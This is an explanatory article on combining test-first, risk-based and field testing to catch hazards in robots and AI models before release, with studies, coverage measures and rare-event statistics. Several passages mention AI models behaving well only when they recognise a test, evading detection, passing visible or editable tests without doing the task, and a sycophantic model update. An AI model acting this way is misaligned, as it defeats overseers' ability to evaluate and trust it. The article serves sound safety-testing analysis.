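# Combining test-first, risk-based and field testing to catch dangerous robots and AI before they cause harm

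## The three kinds of testing and the claim made for them

Software testing means running a program and checking whether it behaves as it should. Nobody can try every possible input, so much of the skill is in choosing which tests to run and when. Engineers have several established ways of choosing. In test-first development, they write the tests before the program. In risk-based testing, they start with the failures that would do the most damage. In field testing, they try the system where people will use it, or on data from that place. These methods come from ordinary software work, but they now matter for robots, which can injure people, and for AI models, which can mislead or endanger many users at once.

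### The proposal

In about 2016 QASymphony, which sold tools for managing software tests, argued that the three methods together could stop dangerous AI before it did harm. The argument appeared in *Can QA Testing Prevent The (Inevitable?) Robot Apocalypse?* ("QA" means quality assurance), a promotional guest post for the technology site Irish Tech News. Most of the post retells film plots, but its last part makes claims specific enough to examine.

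The boldest claim concerns deception by a very capable AI, which might behave one way with human testers and another with the general public. QASymphony held that automated tests, run constantly against the smallest units of the code, would expose such a system early and force it to shut down. The company conceded that testing might not restrict how an AI evolves, but offered the tests as a safety net.

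According to QASymphony, risk-based testing would curb needless force by robots. Testers of an armed police robot would consider what could go wrong in each situation and the value of each response. They might find that lethal force has little or no value except in extreme cases, and recommend rubber bullets or software that limits the robot to one shot at a time. On values, the post cited researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology who were using children's stories to teach robots acceptable behaviour. Testers could check whether a robot had learned this behaviour by placing it in increasingly complex real situations, such as a choice between queuing to buy an item and stealing it.

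The post reports no experiment and no case in which the methods caught a dangerous machine. Later evidence comes from a disinfection robot, driverless cars and language models that companies released or held back. QASymphony's most practical example was a delivery robot. If testers check only whether the package arrives on time, they don't examine the risk that the robot runs someone over while moving fast to meet that goal.

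### Hazards, failures and oracles

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, defines a failure as a system's inability to do what its requirements demand, and a fault as the underlying mistake, such as wrong or missing code. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not it does. Harm is the injury, damage or loss itself. Suppose a company is building a small robot to carry parcels along pavements. It is a hazard if the robot rolls off the kerb into an empty road, and harm occurs if a cyclist then swerves to avoid it and falls.

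Failures and hazards only partly overlap. A parcel that arrives an hour late is a failure but endangers nobody. A robot that waits across a dropped kerb, exactly where it was designed to wait, may force a wheelchair user into the traffic while meeting every requirement, so tests that check only for failures will pass it.

Chur and colleagues describe a test case as a starting state, an input, an expected outcome and a final state. They illustrate this with a restaurant robot that starts in the kitchen and receives the coordinates of table 3. It must get there without a collision and without exceeding 0.8 metres per second, and must stop within 0.3 metres of the table. The test oracle is whatever decides if the result is right. It can check the speed limit by comparing two numbers, but a requirement such as "gives way to pedestrians considerately" needs somebody to watch and judge, and two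 observers may disagree. The literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) notes that for many programs there is no easy way to know the right answer in advance, which testers call the oracle problem. The problem is worse for robots because several responses to the same situation can be acceptable.

### The three methods on one robot

A test-first programmer begins before the speed controller exists. The programmer writes a test that simulates a downhill pavement and fails if the robot ever exceeds 0.8 metres per second, then writes the controller and keeps changing it until the test passes. Kent Beck revived this way of working in the mid-1990s. Beck, in *Canon TDD*, sets out five steps:

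1. List the situations in which the new behaviour should work.
2. Turn exactly one of them into a runnable test.
3. Change the code until that test and all earlier ones pass.
4. Tidy the design if it needs tidying.
5. Return to the second step until the list is empty.

Writing the test first keeps the expected value independent of the program's output. Beck warns against copying that output into the test as the "expected" value, since the test then checks nothing. If the controller wrongly allows 1.8 metres per second and the programmer pastes in 1.8, the test will pass despite the error. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that language models make the same mistake, tending to write tests that capture what a program does rather than what its programmers intended. Such tests can still score well on coverage, the share of the code (or of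 some other defined set) that the tests have exercised.

Test-first development is good at catching violations of known rules quickly and repeatedly. If a later change to the navigation software lets the robot exceed its speed limit, the existing test fails the same day, whereas a street trial might take weeks to reveal the problem. But the method covers only the situations someone has written a test for.

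Teams use risk-based testing to decide what goes at the top of that list. *A taxonomy of risk-based testing* (Felderer and Schieferdecker, 2019) defines risk exposure as the likelihood of a failure multiplied by its impact, which is the cost or severity of the failure if it happens in use. For the parcel robot, a team might score each factor from 1 to 5. The scores here are invented.

| What could go wrong | Likelihood | Severity | Exposure |
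|---|---|---|---|
| Robot blocks a dropped kerb and a wheelchair user enters the road | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Robot does not stop for a child stepping out of a doorway | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Parcel arrives late | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Battery catches fire at the depot | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The team would test from the top down. It would stage the doorway scene with a dummy many times and at different speeds, even though a short trial on a real street might never produce that scene. The method's particular strength is that it directs effort to rare but serious events.

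One weakness of the table is that it gives a late parcel and a battery fire the same score, though few people would treat them alike. Felderer and Schieferdecker distinguish numerical estimates, which allow arithmetic, from ratings such as low, medium and high, which allow only sorting and comparison. Scores out of five are often closer to ratings. Some teams therefore use severity alone to decide how thoroughly to test a safeguard. The estimates may come from a formal model, records of past failures or what Felderer and Schieferdecker call pure gut feeling. The table also leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of.

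Field testing is the main remedy for that gap. The company sends the robot down a real pavement, and an attendant walks behind it with a stop button. The robot meets wet leaves, a mirrored shopfront, a dog on a long lead and teenagers who stand in its way to see what happens. Any of these might confuse it, and perhaps none was on the team's list. In *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical or even impossible to guarantee a robot's correct behaviour at the design stage, partly because people are hard to model and partly because the robot changes its surroundings as it acts.

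The wider term "field-based testing" also includes laboratory tests in which engineers replay sensor data the robot recorded on the street. Caldas and colleagues use "offline" field testing for running a separate copy of the system in the real setting, and "online" for testing the working system itself. Online tests are the most realistic, but they bring safety and privacy problems.

The dangers a field trial can reveal depend on where and when it takes place. Every system has an operational profile, the mix of situations it meets in real use and how often it meets each. Two weeks of testing on a quiet suburban street in September is a poor guide to conditions in a city centre in December, and a danger that arises once in many thousands of trips will probably not appear during a short trial in either place. Field tests are also expensive and hard to repeat. Even so, Chur and colleagues found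 41 robotics papers on field-based testing and only three on unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. These figures may not reflect what companies do. The researchers also identify a practical problem with testing late: when the whole robot misbehaves, engineers struggle to tell which part is responsible.

### Why learned systems are harder to test

In conventional code, the speed limit is a line that somebody wrote, and a test can check it. A language model, which learns to produce text from many examples, has no such line for honesty or caution. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one stage of training in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Engineers choose the signals and their weights but do not write the resulting behaviour.

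This weakens QASymphony's claim about deception, which relied on tests of the code's smallest units. Such tests can check the software that runs a model, but no unit in it corresponds to "does not deceive". Developers can still automate tests of the whole model's behaviour, but a model that can tell a tester from an ordinary user may also recognise an automated test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it manages severe risks, grades models partly on this ability. The lowest of its three tiers for loss of control includes a model that can understand, if prompted, that it is being evaluated. The middle tier describes a model that can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods.

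Models are also harder to test because they may respond differently to the same input each time, while conventional code usually gives the same answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. By the same calculation, a model that does something hazardous on one attempt in four has about a 42% chance of looking harmless in three attempts.

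A robot can encounter almost anything on a street, and a user can type almost anything into a chatbot. The possible answers are just as varied, so the oracle, the part of a test that judges whether an answer is right, can itself be a source of error. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it didn't match "96.124991…". After the company fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. These faults made the model look worse than it was, but a faulty oracle in a safety test could also pass a dangerous model.

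### The same methods for AI models

The closest counterpart to a test suite is the offline evaluation, a fixed set of prompts or tasks on which developers score a model before release. The grader, which serves as the oracle, may be code, a person or another model. An offline evaluation is test-first only if developers write it before the model can do the task, and many do not. Anthropic recommends writing the evaluation first, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It also advises testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not, because a team that checks only whether a model searches the web when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything.

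The counterpart to risk-based testing is red-teaming by risk area, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, starting with the most severe kinds of harm. OpenAI names four areas: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The company estimates probability and severity for every area except manipulation, where its approach is still at an early stage and it expects to rely more on monitoring after release. It also borrows from test-first development by setting in advance the scores that would indicate a dangerous level of capability. The company says it will not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high, a type of condition called a release gate.

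For AI models, field testing now takes the form of A/B tests and staged releases. In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the old one. In a staged release, it widens access step by step and watches for trouble. Both show how people really use a model, which no fixed set of prompts can do. But no one supervises each user, ready to stop the model if something goes wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that when a company relies on monitoring live use, problems reach users before the company knows of them. It recommends combining methods so that one catches what another misses, which depends on the methods missing different problems.

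European law includes much the same combination. Article 9 of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, will require providers of high-risk systems to identify and estimate foreseeable risks, and to test the systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Tests in real-world conditions are optional.

### What counts as "caught before harm"

A danger counts as caught before harm only if someone found the hazard, someone understood it, and the finding changed the decision to release. Suppose the parcel robot's log records that it passed 20 centimetres from a child. If an engineer dismisses the reading as sensor noise, the hazard is on record but nobody has understood it. If the engineer recognises a near miss but the company launches on Monday as planned, the test has still protected no one. A delay, a repair, a lower speed limit or a smaller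 launch area would each count as a changed decision if the finding was the reason for it.

An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model falls short of this standard. Before launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify it as a hazard. OpenAI weighed their unease against good evaluation scores and a favourable A/B test, released the update, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete.

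The standard also applies to limited releases, where the company is deciding whether to extend access. If a trial on one street reveals that the robot ignores children in doorways, and the company keeps it off every other street until it has fixed the problem, the trial has caught the danger, unless the company learned of the problem because the robot knocked a child down.

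## Experiments on testing methods, alone and together

It is easier to study how well the three methods catch faults in ordinary programs than how well they catch hazards in robots. Researchers can plant a known number of faults in a program, assign people to different methods and count what each group finds. Most of this research concerns test-first development, and the results conflict.

### Writing the tests first

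The most favourable results come from companies. In 2008 Nachiappan Nagappan of Microsoft and colleagues published a comparison of four pairs of teams, three at Microsoft and one at IBM, in which one team had worked test-first and the other had not. According to InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009), the teams in each pair shared a product, programming languages and a higher-level manager. No team knew during development that researchers would study it.

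The researchers compared defects per thousand lines of code before release. The test-first teams had lower defect density than their comparison teams, by 39% for IBM's device drivers, 62% for Windows, 76% for MSN and 91% for Visual Studio, based on the ratios that Kelly (2010) reproduces. Managers estimated that the method added 15–35% to initial development time. Nagappan told Chang, in *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, that 35% would add four months to a twelve-month project, but that much lower maintenance costs after release offset the delay. In an earlier report on the same IBM project, Maximilien and Williams put the defect rate at about half that of a similar system whose programmers had tested it ad hoc.

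These differences are large, but we cannot tell from four pairs of teams what caused them. Some of the teams were tiny, and the Windows team had only two members. Aranda (2012), in *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, considers the study one of the stronger ones, but notes that the Microsoft teams chose the method themselves and that nobody checked how closely they followed it. Programmers who volunteer for a demanding way of working may also be more careful in other ways. Defect density counts a misspelt menu the same as a crash, so these figures do not show whether the method caught the most dangerous faults.

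The advantage of writing tests first mostly disappears in controlled experiments, where researchers decide who uses which method. At the University of Oulu in Finland, 58 students spent three hours writing a program to score a bowling game. Some wrote each test before the code, and the others wrote it after each small piece of code. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the programs and found no significant difference in correctness or productivity. Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues repeated the experiment in Italy with 21 graduate students, each of whom used both methods (*An External Replication on the Effects of Test-driven Development*). To reduce bias, researchers in Madrid extracted the data and others in London analysed them, and neither group knew the purpose of the experiment. They again found no significant difference in correctness (p = 0.82), although 21 people are too few to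 rule out a modest difference.

A much larger project, *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* by Santos, Vegas and colleagues, avoids that problem. It included twelve experiments with 411 participants at eight universities and four companies. The participants, all new to test-first development, had two and a half hours for each small programming task, such as steering a vehicle around obstacles on a grid. The researchers compared test-first development with iterative test-last development, in which programmers also work in short cycles but write each test just after the code it checks.

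Each program's score was the percentage of hidden tests it passed. On average, people scored about 7 percentage points lower when they wrote the tests first than when they wrote them afterwards. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 14.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Three of the twelve experiments gave a significant result on their own, and in all three people scored higher when they wrote tests afterwards. Professionals' scores dropped more than students', perhaps because professionals had firmer habits to change. Average scores were low with either method, mostly between 25% and 50%.

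### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared test-first development with. Santos and colleagues also collected 36 earlier studies, whose results ranged from 39% worse with test-first development to 267% better. Most compared it with "waterfall" development, in which programmers finish the whole system before testing it. Test-first teams differ from waterfall teams both in writing tests earlier and in working in short cycles that each end with a check. Fucci and colleagues cite a review of both kinds of comparison, which found that in academic studies, test-first development improved quality by 24% compared with waterfall development but reduced it by 13% compared with iterative test-last development.

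That suggests the benefit comes from the short cycles. In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016) examined this by recording how 39 professionals worked during five-day workshops at two companies. From 82 recordings, each of one person completing one task, they measured how long each cycle of coding and testing lasted, how much the cycles varied in length, how many began with a test, and how much time people spent tidying the code. They then looked for the combination of measures that best predicted how correct the code was.

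Shorter cycles were associated with more correct programs, while writing the test before or after the code made no important difference. In the model, cutting cycle length from about 50 minutes to eight was associated with an improvement of up to 14%, though going below the usually recommended five to ten minutes brought little further improvement. Keeping cycles similar in length also seemed to help, but this was less certain. Tidying the code, the fourth of Beck's five steps, was associated with worse results, possibly because programmers added untested features while tidying.

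Nobody assigned the cycle lengths, so better programmers may just work in shorter steps. The measures together explained only about 12% of the variation in correctness. On average the participants began a third of their cycles with a test, and none did so every time, so the results may not hold for programmers who always write the test first.

Experience could also explain part of the gap. Case studies follow teams for months or years, whereas most experiments train novices for a few days, and people may need longer to benefit. *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?* (Ghafari, Gross and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence on both sides. In one review, studies that scored high on both rigour and relevance to industry showed a clear improvement in quality. But in a five-month experiment, students who adopted the method wrote more tests without producing better software.

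Ghafari and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in how the method is defined, who participates, what tasks they do, the type of project and what the method is compared with. Santos (2020) adds details of the set-up, such as whether participants receive part of the code in advance or may work outside the laboratory. Ghafari and colleagues also cite a study that observed 2,443 developers for two and a half years. Only 2.2% of the sessions in which they ran tests followed a strict test-first pattern, and people who said they used the method often did not.

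In the experiments with iterative test-last development, everyone wrote tests and only the timing differed, so the results don't show that tests are useless. The practical lesson for the team building the parcel robot is to test after every small change instead of at the end. The studies also don't cover one reason for setting the pass mark early, which is to stop a company from lowering it after a bad result, because the programmers had no product to launch and no control over the hidden tests that graded them.

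In financial software that researchers followed for eight years, the tests grew much faster than the code they tested, so the team had to prune and prioritise them. Risk-based testing is meant to solve the problem of deciding which tests matter most.

### Evidence on risk-based testing

There is much less evidence for risk-based testing than for test-first development. Michael Felderer, Rudolf Ramler and others have studied its use in industry, but a study of a company that has adopted the method cannot show what the same testers would have found by working in a different order. A fair experiment would give two groups the same number of hours to test the same program, which would contain planted faults of varying severity. One group would test in order of risk and the other would not, and the researchers would count the serious faults each group found. Many trials of test-first development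 have compared groups in roughly this way.

The argument for risk-based testing is still reasonable. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) notes that faults differ greatly in how often they make a program fail. A method that finds many faults may therefore improve reliability very little if those faults rarely cause failures. The same reasoning applies to severity, since ten faults that delay parcels matter less than one that stops the robot from detecting a child. But this supports risk-based testing only if the team's risk estimates are roughly right. If the team wrongly rates the sensor fault as unlikely, testing in order of risk will delay the test that would have found it.

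In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot arm sorting objects on a conveyor belt beside a human worker. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, located the worker's hands in the camera image. The researchers started from one danger, the arm coming too close to the worker, and listed conditions that might cause it, including lighting and belt speed. A search program then ran the simulation repeatedly, using the distance between arm and worker in each run to choose conditions likely to bring them closer.

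The search found that the arm could break the safety distance when the belt sped up from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, a real hazard that the researchers identified without endangering anyone. However, they left for later work a comparison with simpler methods, such as choosing conditions at random, so it is unclear how much the focus on risk contributed.

### Why combinations can find more

Software engineers have long believed that several testing techniques find more faults than one, which Wagner calls a well-known heuristic. Experiments support this belief. Victor Basili and Richard Selby (1987) compared code reading to two kinds of testing and found that different techniques were better at finding different types of fault. Murray Wood and colleagues (1997) repeated the comparison and found that combinations of techniques did better than single ones.

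Littlewood and colleagues worked out when a combination helps and by how much. They start from the observation that some faults are harder to find than others. For each fault, method A has some chance of missing it, and so does method B. Suppose that for any particular fault the two methods miss independently, so that the chance of both missing it is the product of their two chances. Averaging that product over all the faults gives:

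chance that both miss a fault = (A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate) + covariance

Covariance measures whether methods A and B tend to miss the same faults. For each fault, A's miss rate minus A's average is multiplied by the same difference for B, and the covariance is the average of these products over all faults. If B tends to miss the same faults as A, the covariance is positive and the pair misses more faults than multiplying their average miss rates would predict. The covariance is negative if B tends to catch the faults that A misses, and the pair then misses fewer faults than two independent methods would.

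Applying the same method twice can never work better than if the two rounds missed faults independently, because the covariance of a method with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative. The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. In practice, the faults that survive one round tend to be those that are hard to find with that method, so a second round usually finds fewer faults than the first.

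The researchers illustrated this with an earlier experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters trained students either to check code by reading it or to test the program by running it. Each student then examined two simulated signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults taken from real signalling work. After exclusions, the results covered 27 checkers and 36 testers. The table gives the average share of faults each approach would miss.

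| Approach | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each, if the methods were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, allowing for covariance | 19.9% | 17.9% |

On both programs, a tester paired with a checker did better than two testers or two checkers. The gain was larger on Program 2, where the two methods had different weaknesses: 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. On Program 1, the covariance between the methods' miss rates was slightly positive, so the pair did a little worse than if the methods had been independent.

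Students worked alone, so the figures for pairs are calculated from their individual miss rates. In practice, a tester who sees a checker's report might look harder elsewhere, or might relax. The model also assumes that programmers always remove a fault once someone finds it. Still, the experiment shows that how well two methods work together depends on the program and its faults, so each method's average performance is not enough to predict it.

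### Three methods and a shared blind spot

To see how much covariance can matter, suppose a company uses three methods, each of which misses 20% of the faults in its robot. If they miss faults independently, the chance that all three miss a given fault is only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that 10% of the faults are hard and the rest are easy. Each method misses 92% of the hard faults and 12% of the easy ones. Its overall miss rate is still 20%:

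(0.10 × 0.92) + (0.90 × 0.12) = 0.20

But the chance that all three methods miss a fault is now:

(0.10 × 0.92³) + (0.90 × 0.12³) ≈ 0.079

The company misses 7.9% of the faults, about ten times as many as the manager expected, and nearly all the missed faults are hard ones. Adding a fourth method with the same weakness would lower the share missed only to 7.2%.

Suppose instead that the company keeps only one of these methods and adds another that is good at finding the hard faults. The new method misses 12% of the hard faults and about 21% of the easy ones, so it also misses 20% overall. Together, the two methods miss only 3.4% of the faults.

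| Methods, each missing 20% of faults | Share that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three that miss independently | 0.8% |
| Three with the same blind spot | 7.9% |
| Four with the same blind spot | 7.2% |
| Two with different blind spots | 3.4% |

Two methods that miss different faults therefore do better than four that miss the same ones. Littlewood and colleagues prove that when methods are equally good on their own, it is best to use as many kinds as possible and divide the effort evenly among them. When they are not equally good, a mix can do worse than repeating one method. In one of their calculations for a new signalling program, two rounds of testing missed 19.2% of faults, while one round each of testing and checking missed 19.4%. The difference is tiny, and the calculation is known to overstate the benefit of repeated testing, but it shows that a weak method is not worth including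 just because it is different.

The parcel robot team's three methods mostly miss different hazards, but all of them can miss one that is both rare and unimagined. Perhaps the robot's camera mistakes a flooded dip for level ground, but only at dusk. No one thought to test for this or ranked it as a risk, and it never happened during the two-week trial.

How a company organises its testing can create further blind spots. If the same three engineers write the tests, rank the risks and choose the street for the trial, one mistaken belief about how pedestrians behave can weaken all three methods. Sharing an oracle (the rule for judging results) is just as dangerous, because a wrong one will pass the same bad behaviour in the laboratory and on the street. Methods that look different can also share a weakness. Before the GPT-4o release, good evaluation scores and a favourable A/B test both gave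 false reassurance.

### What changes with learned systems

The covariance formula applies to any list of hazards, but the numbers it needs are far harder to obtain for a robot or a language model. The railway researchers knew all sixteen faults because they had planted them, whereas nobody has a complete list of the hazardous things a learned system might do. A company can measure how well its methods catch the hazards it knows about, but the result may be a poor guide to how well they catch the others.

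Repair is also less certain for learned components. In the model of Littlewood and colleagues, a programmer removes a fault after someone finds it. Engineers often fix a learned component by retraining it, which can change behaviour that was previously acceptable, so the old test results may no longer apply. Repair is harder still for the robot arm that inspired the work of Adigun and colleagues, because the arm keeps learning from its human partner while it works. They also point out that engineers lack a systematic way to connect an error in a learned component, such as failing to recognise a hand, with a failure of the whole machine.

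Evaluation awareness could undermine the assumption that methods miss a given fault independently. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every method it recognises will miss the same hidden behaviour, however different the methods look to the company. The experiments on test-first development also assume that programmers cannot see the tests used to grade their work. That assumption may fail for a coding model, which may pass tests it can see or edit without doing the task.

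For robots, the most useful way to vary the tests may be to try the learned component both on its own and as part of the system it controls. Adigun and colleagues cite studies in which testing a learned component separately revealed fewer safety violations than testing it while it controlled a system that responded to its decisions. A company that has checked its hand detector on two collections of photographs may therefore learn more from running the whole robot arm in simulation than from checking the detector on a third collection.

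## How much testing would reveal a rare danger

Companies often use a coverage score and the number of trials that passed without harm to help decide when to stop testing. Both can look reassuring while a serious hazard remains. A coverage score leaves out whatever nobody thought to count, and a run of harmless trials rules out only dangers common enough to have shown up during them.

### What coverage counts

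The oldest measures of testing show how much of a program's code the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of lines they run, and decision coverage is the share of branches they run, such as the two outcomes of "if the path is blocked".

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. They drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' tests for five large Java programs and measured each subset's coverage. They then used a tool to make thousands of small changes to the code, such as reversing a condition, and counted how many of these artificial faults each subset detected. Subsets with higher coverage usually detected more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among subsets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was typically low to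 moderate. For one program, a library for handling dates, the correlation fell from at least 0.8 to about zero when subsets of the same size were compared. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault finding no better than a simple count of the lines run.

Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this kind of comparison with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They point out that developers don't write tests by drawing them at random until they reach a fixed number. Size and coverage also rise together, so holding size constant is bound to make coverage look less important, and the true link may be stronger than the 2014 figures suggest. Even so, a test can run a line without checking what the line did, so Inozemtseva and Holmes's advice to use coverage to find neglected code, but not to treat a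 high score as proof of good tests, is still sensible.

For robots, missing code is the more serious problem. Suppose the parcel robot's software distinguishes between dry, wet and icy pavements. Testers could run every line of it and never notice that it has no code for handling snow. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) use this gap in *Situation coverage* to show the limits of judging tests by how much of the code they run.

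Testers can count conditions instead. Suppose the team lists ten factors that might affect the robot, such as light, slope and crowding, and gives each one five possible values. There are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, complete combinations, far too many to stage. But there are only 45 ways to choose two factors, and each pair of factors has 25 combinations of values, for 1,125 pairs of values in all. Each test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 of those pairs. With a technique called pairwise testing, a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 1,125.

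Richard Kuhn and others at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied whether this shortcut is safe by counting how many factors had to coincide to cause real failures. In medical devices, it took between one and four. Across thousands of failure reports from various fields, it almost never took more than six, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*. Most failures involved only one or two factors, as NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains, but pairwise testing can still miss many faults. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which it could have identified anywhere from 50% to 97% of them. To cover every combination of six factors in the robot example, the team would need at least 5⁶, or 15,625, tests, which is feasible in simulation but hardly on a pavement.

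In an early summary, NIST called its evidence, which came from conventional software, "certainly not conclusive". A neural network may respond to a pattern spread across the many thousands of pixel values in a camera image, so there is less reason to expect its failures to depend on six factors or fewer. The method also tests only the conditions the team lists. If the listed surfaces are dry, wet, icy, leafy and gravelly, the team can cover every combination without testing the flooded dip at dusk.

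Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside neural networks, where nearly every input runs the same code. In 2017 the paper "DeepXplore" proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons (its small calculating units) that the tests activate. Three years later Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage produced tests that detected fewer defects and used inputs that were less natural. Later proposals, including one by Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues in 2023, are based on patterns across a whole layer of neurons. All these measures describe activity inside the network, so the team can't use them to find which parts of the outside world its tests have left out.

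Alexander and colleagues proposed situation coverage to fill that gap for robots. They imagine a courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up. It plans to stop on the grass, but the grass is covered in snow and the robot slides towards a group of children. In another example, the robot mistakes the object on top of an ice-cream van for a weapon and swerves through a garden fence. To measure situation coverage, testers list the elements of a robot's surroundings and count how many of them, or of their combinations, the robot has encountered. The count can be coarse, recording only whether the test area contained things such as trees, parked cars and a humpback bridge. It can also include what the robot did, such as overtaking a parked car or following a slower vehicle.

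People who list situations may not repeat the programmers' mistaken assumptions, so their tests could catch more of what the programmers overlooked. But they must decide which situations count as the same. If they treat "pedestrian ahead" as one situation, they are assuming that the robot will respond to a wheelchair user as it does to someone on foot. Alexander and colleagues call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. A team could also reach a high score with many easy tests, each containing one new element. The 2015 report proposed checking the measure by planting faults in a robot and seeing whether the tests found them, but did not include such an experiment.

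### How many trials without harm

Even with a perfect list of situations, the team would not know how often to test each one. A robot might stop for a child in a doorway 99 times and fail to stop the hundredth time.

Suppose the robot has the same small chance *p* of causing harm on every trip, and that what happens on one trip does not affect the next. The chance of completing *n* trips without harm is then:

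(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, a team whose robot completes 300 trips without harm can claim with 95% confidence that the robot harms someone on no more than 1% of trips. This is a weak claim, because a fleet making 1,000 trips a day could harm ten people daily and still be within the limit.

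The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the robot is safe.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015, though Waymo, which took over the project, has since driven many times that distance.

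The table applies the rule to the rates that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers, and to an invented rate for a chatbot.

| Harm | Rate | Distance or conversations without it for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
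| Dangerous chatbot answer | 1 per 10 million conversations | 30 million conversations |

Road testing can therefore provide useful evidence about crashes and injuries long before it can provide much about deaths. The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to wait for about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that, as a result, it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are already on the road.

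A chatbot can complete trials much faster than a car, but it also has far more opportunities to do harm. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations would contain 0.1 such answers on average, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%. If users then held a billion conversations with the model, it would give about 100 dangerous answers. The difference in scale is often larger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions of queries a day.

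The calculation also assumes that someone recognises each dangerous answer. If an automated grader detects only half of them, the company needs 60 million conversations instead of 30 million. In 30 million conversations with roughly three real cases, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 would also produce about 3,000 false alarms to check.

A million conversations are not always a million independent trials. If the company generates them from 500 templates, it may have tested little more than 500 different situations. Replaying real conversations through a new model reduces this problem, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold for detecting new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, a rate 300 times higher than one in 10 million.

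### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Aircraft engineers often aim for at most a one-in-a-billion chance that a flight-control computer will fail dangerously during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to check this by testing. A system that only just met the target would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. That single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

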